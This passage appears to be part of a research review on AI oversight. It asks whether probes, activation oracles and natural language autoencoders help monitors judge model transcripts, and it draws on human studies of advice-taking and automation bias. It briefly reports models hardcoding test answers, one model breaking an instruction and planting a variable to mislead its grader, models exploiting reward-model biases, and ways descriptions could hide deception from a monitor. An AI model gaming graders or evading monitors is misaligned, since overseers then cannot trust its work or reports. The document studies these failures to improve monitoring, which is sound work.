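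Noisy output can also distract agents from better questions. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations in which Petri, an automated auditing program, had already tested the model. With the summaries, agents recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but those with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. A tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty was more harmful. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, agents pursued these false leads, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

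The remaining explanation is that an agent can see the right evidence and still not work out what it means. For the models that hardcoded test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding. Other models became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

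A monitor with a probe score has an easier job than these agents. The score is already in its prompt, so it doesn't have to decide to call a tool, and it has a specific misbehaviour to look for. But a deception probe that fires on an honest confession, as Apollo Research's did, could still lead the monitor to look for a lie that isn't there, much as the steered admissions misled the agents. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model, well behind today's best, and more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

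### Descriptions of activations in words

Some AuditBench tools turn an activation into text, which is a very different auxiliary signal from a score. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions, such as "What language is this text in?", about an activation that researchers insert into its prompt. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the monitored model together. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery.

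Descriptions of a model's activations can convey information that a single score cannot. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable declaring that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the variable as a way to mislead it. Its written output contained none of this reasoning. A deception probe might also have scored high there, but the score would not have shown that the model was thinking about a grader.

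The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the text and found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore gave more weight to themes and recurring claims when reading descriptions. But they could check only claims about the text, and a monitor has no similar way to check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning, which are the ones it needs.

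Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. If the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before recovering the activation, every reconstruction score would stay the same. But a monitor reading the descriptions would mistake deception for honesty and vice versa.

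Scores computed from the descriptions have the same calibration problem as probe scores. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the model had expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from a response of several thousand mostly missed the relevant passage. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that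 the model suspected nothing.

The wording of a question can also affect an activation oracle's answer. In the same study, simple rewordings shifted the oracles' results by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. If a monitor finds a transcript suspicious and then asks an oracle whether the model was being deceptive, the answer may partly reflect the monitor's suspicion, so treating it as independent confirmation would be double counting.

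### Monitors that read the description instead of the transcript

Denamganaï measured how much a monitor can learn from the descriptions alone. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a generator wrote a short true account of the conversation, along with fluent rivals that changed one or two of its claims. Monitors then ranked the accounts. Wording can give away the true account even to a monitor with no useful evidence, so Denamganaï also ran each monitor on evidence shuffled between conversations and reported

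gain = (result with real evidence − result with shuffled evidence) / (perfect result − result with shuffled evidence)

If a monitor scores 0.40 with shuffled evidence and 0.52 with the real evidence, for example, its gain is 0.12/0.60 = 20%.

A language model had a gain of 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. When it read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder instead, its gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With answers from an activation oracle, its gain was 19%. Monitors using the descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, so the descriptions preserved the topic but lost most of the detail needed to reject a false account. For Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser read its descriptions just as well, so a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor does not explain the loss.

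This comparison puts the descriptions at a disadvantage, because every question in it can be answered from the transcript. A real monitor would have both the transcript and the descriptions, and would need help with questions the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï tested whether monitors could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of that information. The trained probe was the better source for this task. That is encouraging for the use of detector scores, although no monitor in the experiment received a score.

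### Adding an internal signal to the transcript

Measuring how much a signal helps a monitor that already has the transcript requires comparing the same monitor with and without the signal. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a prediction task. The researchers collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from real user conversations, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

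A predictor agent read the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had measured the actual change by running the edit, and they kept only clear cases, in which the frequency had changed by at least 50 points or at most 15. The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five queries to one of three tools. The table gives its AUROC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B.

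| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and tokens per query for Opus 4.8, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no improvement. The task differs from monitoring because the predictor judges the effect of an edit rather than whether the model misbehaved. But it still requires a difficult judgement about a model's behaviour, the correct answer is known, and the predictors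 were far stronger than the overseer in AuditBench.

### Redundant, ignored or misread

The predictors took the tools into account. Opus 4.8 reversed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, depending on the tool. Ignoring the tools was a bigger problem in AuditBench, where agents had to decide to call a tool and think of something useful to do with it.

Signals from inside a model help less than expected largely because they repeat information already in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for hints that the edited part of the prompt had caused the behaviour, without knowing which edits had changed it. The model found hints for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not, so a hint has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The hints alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with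 0.77 for a predictor reading the transcript. Adding the hints to that predictor's answers raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The researchers combined the two outside the predictor, so the small gain could not have resulted from the predictor misusing the descriptions.

Redundancy can't explain Gemini's drop from 0.793 to 0.654, because an overseer that handled redundant information perfectly would do no worse with it than without it. Opus 4.8 had a milder form of the problem. More than 80% of the answers it reversed after reading the autoencoder's descriptions changed to "this edit has no effect", whether or not that was true. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. These changes roughly cancel out, so they don't show up in the overall AUROC.

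A likely reason is that the predictor treated a description's failure to mention a cause as evidence that the edit would not matter. The descriptions stated the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, so the lack of such a statement means almost nothing. Even the lack of any hint is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.76 (53% against 70%) before allowing for the overlap with the transcript. In one example from an earlier run, Gemma was given a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" and wrote a story about his secret charity work. Changing "crew" to "fans" stopped this. The description at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme, and the predictor cut its probability that the edit would matter from 34% to 20%, which halves the odds. A monitor makes the same mistake when it treats a low score from an insensitive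 probe as a sign of safety.

A description can also lead the predictor to abandon a correct reading of the text. In another early run, Gemma called a tool with the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool. With only the transcript, the predictor noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would change the behaviour. The descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 32%. Changing the default did change the behaviour. The predictor might have kept its first answer if it had weighed the visible source of the name against the autoencoder's history of inventing plausible details.

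But large changes to a prediction were sometimes right. Gemma had misexplained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor put a 25% probability on Gemma giving the same explanation if it saw the fragment without the surrounding code. The descriptions it then read were all about compiler optimisation, and none was about decompiled code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor correctly raised its probability to 72%. Telling the predictor to distrust the descriptions would have prevented the error about Twitch, but it might also have prevented this correct prediction.

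### When the signal contains something new

Internal signals have helped more when researchers have planted a behaviour by training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores its answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. With descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, the agent could discover that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, the descriptions brought no benefit, because a simple search almost immediately found the documents describing the biases. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly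 looked there instead, and the descriptions raised its success rate.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for an overseer because they leave concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, and the overseer only has to notice them. In their own study, the causes of the behaviours were already in the prompt, and the overseer had to work out which part mattered. If they are right, a monitor should gain most from an internal signal when the monitored model has a hidden goal, and less when it misuses instructions the monitor can read. The success with planted behaviours may not extend to goals that arise in ordinary training, which could leave fainter traces.

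### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text when it audits models before release. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Such a check is often impossible, for example when the question is whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in those cases Anthropic mostly hedges in its published reports about how far to trust the tools. This caution fits the evidence that the descriptions mix real information about a model with plausible inventions and can mislead even strong overseers.

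Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because it is concerned that text-only monitors will catch less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As more of a model's reasoning goes unwritten, internal signals could add more to what a monitor can learn from the transcript. Current tools may not provide this benefit, however. In the main experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the models wrote no separate reasoning before they answered, and the tools still added nothing.

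## How do people weigh advice and automated alarms?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move towards advice and how far they should have moved. Over the same period, researchers in aviation and medicine have studied how people respond to automated alarms. This evidence is only indirect for AI monitors, because all of it comes from human participants. But the experiments often record what a person thought before the advice arrived and how accurate the advice was, which makes it easier to tell whether the person used the advice badly or the advice was useless.

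### First estimate, advice, final estimate

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person called the judge estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, the students saw each of their answers next to one drawn at random from a pool of other students' answers, and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

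The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student guesses that the canal opened in 1905, sees 1830 as advice and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means that the student kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that the student adopted the advice. The midpoint, 1867.5, would have been within two years of the actual opening in 1869.

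The mean weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27. The advice was about as accurate as the students' own first answers, with mean errors of 50 and 56 years, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. Only two of the 30 students had a mean weight of 0.5 or more.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this tendency egocentric discounting. Their judges could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found something similar when participants learned to make predictions from a set of cues. According to Yaniv, those participants moved 20% to 30% of the way towards their advisor's estimates.

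How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate it is and how far its errors overlap with the judge's. If neither source is biased, the weight that minimises the mean squared error of the final estimate is

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

where σ_J and σ_A are the typical sizes of the judge's and the advisor's errors and ρ is the correlation between them. When the two are equally accurate, w is 0.5. If the advisor's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's, w is 0.2 when the errors are independent and 0 when their correlation is 0.5. If the judge's errors are twice as large, the corresponding weights are 0.8 and 1.

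The weight people give advice varies much less than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. The average weight was 32% when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The age, gender and culture of the person receiving the advice made no difference.

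Judges can even give substantial weight to advice that contains no information. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice by moving the judge's first answer 15 to 75 years earlier or later. Half of this advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Judges gave it average weights between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on how much they knew and how far the advice was from their first answer, and their accuracy barely improved. They gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed the right way, perhaps because they could remember something that supported it. Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low or too high therefore depends on the quality of the advice.

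Discounting the advice did not reduce accuracy much in the first experiment. The advice reduced the students' mean error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3% to 6%. This is because, when two estimates are independent and equally accurate, giving one of them a weight of 0.27 achieves 79% of the possible reduction in mean squared error. Discounting may matter more for a monitor that has to make a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier example of a suspicious transcript that a probe had flagged, the right probability was 67%, but a monitor that gave the flag half its proper weight arrived at 24%. If the developer had set the monitor to halt the agent at 50%, it would have let the agent continue.

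### Why judges hold on to their first estimates

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. Someone who remembers that the Suez Canal was new when Verdi wrote *Aida* has grounds for their own date but sees none for the advisor's answer of 1830. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, and they did. The more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. In a second experiment, the weight that knowledgeable judges gave to advice fell from 0.33 when it was close to their own answer to 0.17 when it was far from it. Less knowledgeable judges showed no such decline.

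Another explanation is anchoring, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes as staying too close to one's initial estimate and thinking too little about the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in the first estimate combined with low trust in the advice. These accounts are compatible, since a person who can recall more reasons is usually more confident too.

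People may also not realise how useful averaging is, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements.

Not knowing how accurate an adviser is does not fully explain discounting either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, showed 89 participants a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way the dots were drifting and how confident they were. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. Most of the seven advisers were modelled on the participant's own performance. For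 example, one was more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but less confident.

The researchers calculated the best possible final answer for every trial from the information the participant had. Participants adapted to the different advisers but still gave too much weight to their own answers and their own confidence, especially when the adviser was good. They also often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to individual decisions. Both errors persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers told participants how accurate and how well calibrated both they and the adviser were. Participants still couldn't see the adviser's reasons, so this result doesn't rule out Yaniv's explanation. But it suggests that stating a detector's error rates may not be enough to make people weigh its output correctly.

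A more charitable view is that discounting advice is a sensible habit when advisors may be misleading. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice, but that trusting too much can be very harmful in everyday life. Salespeople and rivals often have a motive to mislead, unlike the advisors in the experiments.

### Averages that hide two kinds of behaviour

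Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that the average weight judges give to advice combines different responses. On some questions judges choose either their own estimate or the adviser's, usually their own, and on others they average the two. If seven judges ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean weight is 0.3, even though no judge moved about a third of the way toward the advice.

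Yaniv's data show some of this spread. Students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of the 450 final answers, around 0.5 in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. The lowest group includes every weight up to 0.3, so these figures can't be used to work out how many students ignored the advice altogether.

Choosing can be better than averaging if one source is far more accurate and the judge can tell which. Soll and Larrick compare the two strategies using the gap in ability between the sources, how likely the judge is to identify the better one, and how redundant the estimates are. Suppose two sources have independent errors, and one typically errs by 1 unit and the other by 3. The mean squared error is 2.5 for the average, 1 for the better source and 9 for the worse. A judge who chooses must pick the better source more than 81% of the time to beat averaging. When the sources are equally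 accurate, choosing has no benefit and loses the accuracy that averaging would have added.

The distinction would also matter for a monitor. A monitor that moves 30% of the way towards every probe score makes many small errors. One that adopts the probe's score on 30% of transcripts and ignores it on the rest gives the probe the same average weight, but it might wrongly stop or clear an agent based on the probe alone.

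Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This is a further mistake unless the advisors all copied from one another, because eight independent opinions deserve much more weight than two.

### When the advisor is an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In some of the experiments, the forecasts predicted how well applicants would do in a business degree. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

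Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They used the judge-advisor procedure and gave participants the same numerical advice under different labels. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

Differences in design largely reconcile the two papers' findings. The judges in *Algorithm Appreciation* had usually not seen the algorithm fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, most participants who had seen no results for either side chose the model, and the aversion appeared after they saw its errors. The alternative to the algorithm also differed. People can be reluctant to give up their own judgement, and Logg and colleagues found weaker appreciation when participants chose between the algorithm and themselves than when the alternative was a stranger's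 estimate. A judge who can move partway towards the advice also risks less than one who has to hand over the whole decision.

Seeing errors also affects how people weigh advice from humans. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people receiving advice form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which people discounted algorithms less than human advisors but lost more trust in the algorithms after an obvious mistake.

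People without such experience can be very receptive. Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), then showed them verdicts from a supposed AI fact-checker, half of which were wrong. When the verdict said only that a claim was likely to be true or false, with no explanation, more than half of the people still moved towards it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied a forecasting game with 69 participants. They estimated that players who received recommendations from two AI systems gave only about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. These players moved much further than Yaniv's students, but they also had two advisors instead of one.

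### Why people can overrate a test result

People sometimes give evidence far too much weight, most famously when they ignore the base rate. Von Felten and colleagues use the example of breast cancer screening in which about 1% of the women tested have cancer. If the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians have instead answered with the test's 80% detection rate, or with the difference between that rate and the share of healthy women it clears.

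On the log-odds scale, a positive test with these error rates should add 2.1. A physician who goes from 1% to 80% has added 6.0, nearly three times the proper weight. This seems to conflict with egocentric discounting, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people underweight base rates in some experiments and overweight them in others, while their caution about advice is consistent. One difference is that a judge has personally reached the first estimate, while the physician in the screening problem has no opinion of her own about the patient, only a base rate she was given.

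A monitor that has a base rate for sabotage, its own reading of the transcript and a detector score could make two mistakes at once. It could give the score too little weight compared with its own reading, and give both too much weight compared with the low base rate. Measuring how much the monitor changes its estimate after seeing the score would reveal only the first mistake.

An aid can also make base-rate neglect worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on balanced data and another on data that overrepresented dengue. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to tell when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With the balanced version, participants got better over time at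 judging when to rely on the advice. A probe trained on data that overrepresents misbehaviour could mislead a monitor in a similar way.

### Following a wrong alarm and missing a silent one

An alarm, unlike an advisor, is silent most of the time, and people can misuse the silence as well as the alarm. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants with the aid made errors of commission, in which they followed a wrong recommendation even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. They also made errors of omission, missing an event because the aid had not flagged it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

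In BashArena, where honest agents routinely edit a firewall's list of permitted addresses, a monitor would make an error of commission if it reported such an edit as sabotage because a probe fired, without checking the user's request. It would make an error of omission if it skimmed past the suspicious Cabo payment because the probe didn't fire. A person who makes the second kind of error may simply have stopped looking, rather than misjudged how much evidence the probe's failure to fire provides. In that case, telling them the probe's miss rate would help only if it made them read the evidence again.

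Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both errors largely to attention. In the studies they reviewed, people checked an automated system less carefully mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably fixed it.

Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, in which people neglect the automation. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this disuse, and they call relying on automation too much misuse. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and blame designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. The earlier example probe has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If one case in a thousand is bad, it produces 80 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones in 100,000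 cases. An operator who checks every alarm will find about 25 false alarms for each real problem.

Ignoring such an alarm can be reasonable when each check takes a long time and a missed case does little harm. But people who have learned to ignore it may also ignore the rare alarm that comes with other signs of trouble, when a check would be worthwhile. Their distrust can also persist after the false alarms stop, because trust is easier to lose than to gain. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and operators who come to trust the quieter system are then more likely to overlook the cases it misses.

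### Radiologists with an AI's probability beside the X-ray

The closest human parallel to a monitor with a probe score comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to examine chest X-rays and give the probability that the patient had a particular abnormality. There were four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with a probability from CheXpert, and the X-ray with both. CheXpert is an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, and it did not receive the clinical history.

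Many lung and heart abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used expert opinion as the standard. Five experienced chest radiologists assessed each of 324 patients, and a case counted as positive if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results held under several other definitions of the standard, including one restricted to cases where the panel was clear.

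The participants received figures on the classifier's accuracy, saw fifty examples of its output and had to answer questions about the task correctly before they could start. Afterwards, only 16% of those surveyed thought the classifier was inaccurate.

To measure how the classifier changed a radiologist's judgement, the researchers needed that person's opinion of the same case with and without it. Thirty-three radiologists assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the classifier and then with it. The other 159 saw each patient only once, which guarded against effects of repetition.

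The classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probability with the radiologist's raised the AUROC to 0.88, so each probability reflected information the other did not. When radiologists could see the classifier's probability, the average gap between it and their own shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

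Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the classifier gave a low probability of an abnormality, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. The classifier also improved their accuracy when they had been uncertain and reduced it when they had confidently ruled out an abnormality. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the extra information would not have made them less accurate in any of these groups of cases.

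To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with a weight on each source:

log-odds after = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's probability) + d × (log-odds from own reading)

Correct use of the evidence requires b = d = 1 and a likelihood ratio that allows for overlap, calculated among cases that look like this one to the radiologist. The researchers call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger. This is a narrower use of "automation bias" than in the flight experiments, where the term covers any failure to check the evidence because an aid is present. They call it signal dependence neglect when people use a ratio calculated across all cases, as if the classifier and the radiologist had looked at different evidence, when both had looked at the same X-ray.

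The version that fitted best ignored the overlap and had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Two versions that allowed for overlap fitted much worse. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20% and then receives a classifier result with a likelihood ratio of 10, with no overlap. The right answer is 71%, but the fitted weights give 35%. The similarity between 0.26 and Yaniv's 0.27 is a coincidence. Yaniv's figure is a fraction of the distance between two estimates, with an ideal near 0.5, while b multiplies a piece of evidence and should be 1.

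The researchers prove that a person who gives full weight to their own reading and too little to the classifier's additional information still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement. Ignoring the overlap between the two, however, can move the person in the wrong direction.

Suppose an X-ray looks suspicious to a radiologist, who puts the probability of an abnormality at 50%, and the classifier gives a middling probability. Among all patients, such a result occurs in 30% of those with the abnormality and 15% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 2. But the classifier tends to give higher probabilities to X-rays that look suspicious. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one, suppose a middling result occurs in 30% of those with the abnormality and 45% of those without it, a ratio of 0.67. The radiologist should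 then lower the estimate to 40%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the classifier's result and their own reading, and gives the classifier a weight of 0.26, raises the estimate to 54%.

The experiment showed the same pattern. When the classifier's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average when they should have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction in which the classifier's result pointed. In these cases, seeing the result increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap neither changed the direction nor exaggerated the result, and seeing it reduced the average error by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, ignoring the overlap left the direction right but made the result look stronger than it was, and seeing it increased the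 average error by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

The overlap also means that correcting underweighting can make an estimate worse. If the radiologist in the example learned to give the classifier full weight but still ignored the overlap, the estimate would rise to 67%, even further from the correct 40%. A monitor could make the same mistake with a transcript full of alarming language. If the probe usually gives such transcripts very high scores, a moderately high score should make the monitor less suspicious, but a monitor that has been told to trust the probe more will become more suspicious.

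The estimates of b and d assume that the probabilities a radiologist gave without the classifier, for several abnormalities, capture everything the radiologist and the classifier both picked up in an X-ray. The researchers used these probabilities because they couldn't observe what the radiologist noticed. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated weights could be off. The experiment directly measured the loss of accuracy when the classifier was uncertain, so that result doesn't depend on the assumption.

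The figures also describe a typical radiologist, and individual weights varied. With the classifier, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the classifier reliably predicted who would benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the classifier alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the classifier's probability should decide each case for one abnormality, a cloudy area in the lungs. Even if missing a case was extremely harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in only about half of the cases, and in most of those the radiologist did better without seeing the classifier's output. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have been to show them the output far more often. The researchers caution that other kinds of AI assistance, such as generative AI, might give different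 results.

### Differences between people and language models

Some causes of human error have no obvious counterpart in a language model. People who check many false alarms get tired and annoyed. A monitor that receives each transcript in a separate request does not see the earlier ones, so a probe's past false alarms cannot lead it to discount the probe's scores unless its prompt includes the probe's record or its training has taught it to discount such scores. Nor does it have a second task to attend to while it reads. Moods also affect how much advice people take. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites experiments in which anxiety and gratitude made people take more advice and anger made them take less.

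Pride and accountability are also human motives, but their absence may make less difference than one would expect. Yaniv's students still discounted advice even though they had little reason to defend a first answer out of pride, since they answered in private, did not have to justify themselves and earned money for accuracy. People also seek advice partly to share responsibility for a decision, and a radiologist might worry about being sued for a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether such worries made radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it, and rejected this explanation because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the classifier's score strongly indicated that nothing was wrong.

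The same difference in access to reasons could apply to a monitor. If it writes an analysis of the transcript before answering, it has its own reasons in full but only a number from the probe. The effect may be stronger if the monitor commits to a judgement before it sees the score, because otherwise it has no first estimate to hold on to.

Ignoring overlap could be the most persistent of the human errors because it doesn't depend on emotion. To avoid it, radiologists would have to know what probabilities the classifier usually gives to similar-looking X-rays, both for patients who have the abnormality and for those who don't. A monitor would need the same information about probe scores on similar transcripts, and neither the transcript nor the score contains it.

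## Do language models defer to scores and tool outputs?

Most people in the advice experiments moved too little towards a second opinion, but language models can move much further. In some recent experiments, they repeated a tool's answer almost every time, or gave an answer a lower score after seeing a low score from an earlier round. None of these experiments gave a monitor a probe score, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from models far weaker than today's best.

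A model can be right to agree with a tool often. For example, a model that classifies 40% of texts correctly should adopt the answers of a classifier that gets 70% right, unless it has good reason to think a particular answer is wrong. To distinguish this from over-reliance, researchers need to know how accurate the model is alone, how accurate the tool is, and whether the model could have recognised when to disagree. Few of the experiments measured all three.

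### Agents that repeat a classifier's answer

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave language-model agents a graph neural network, a trained classifier that uses the links between items and resembles a probe in some respects. The agents had to assign each paper in a citation network to one of 40 classes. They read at most the first 500 characters of the paper's title and abstract. They could also request the network's predicted class with a confidence, the probability of a link to another paper, and an anomaly score. According to the tool's description, a higher anomaly score meant the network was more likely to be wrong about the paper.

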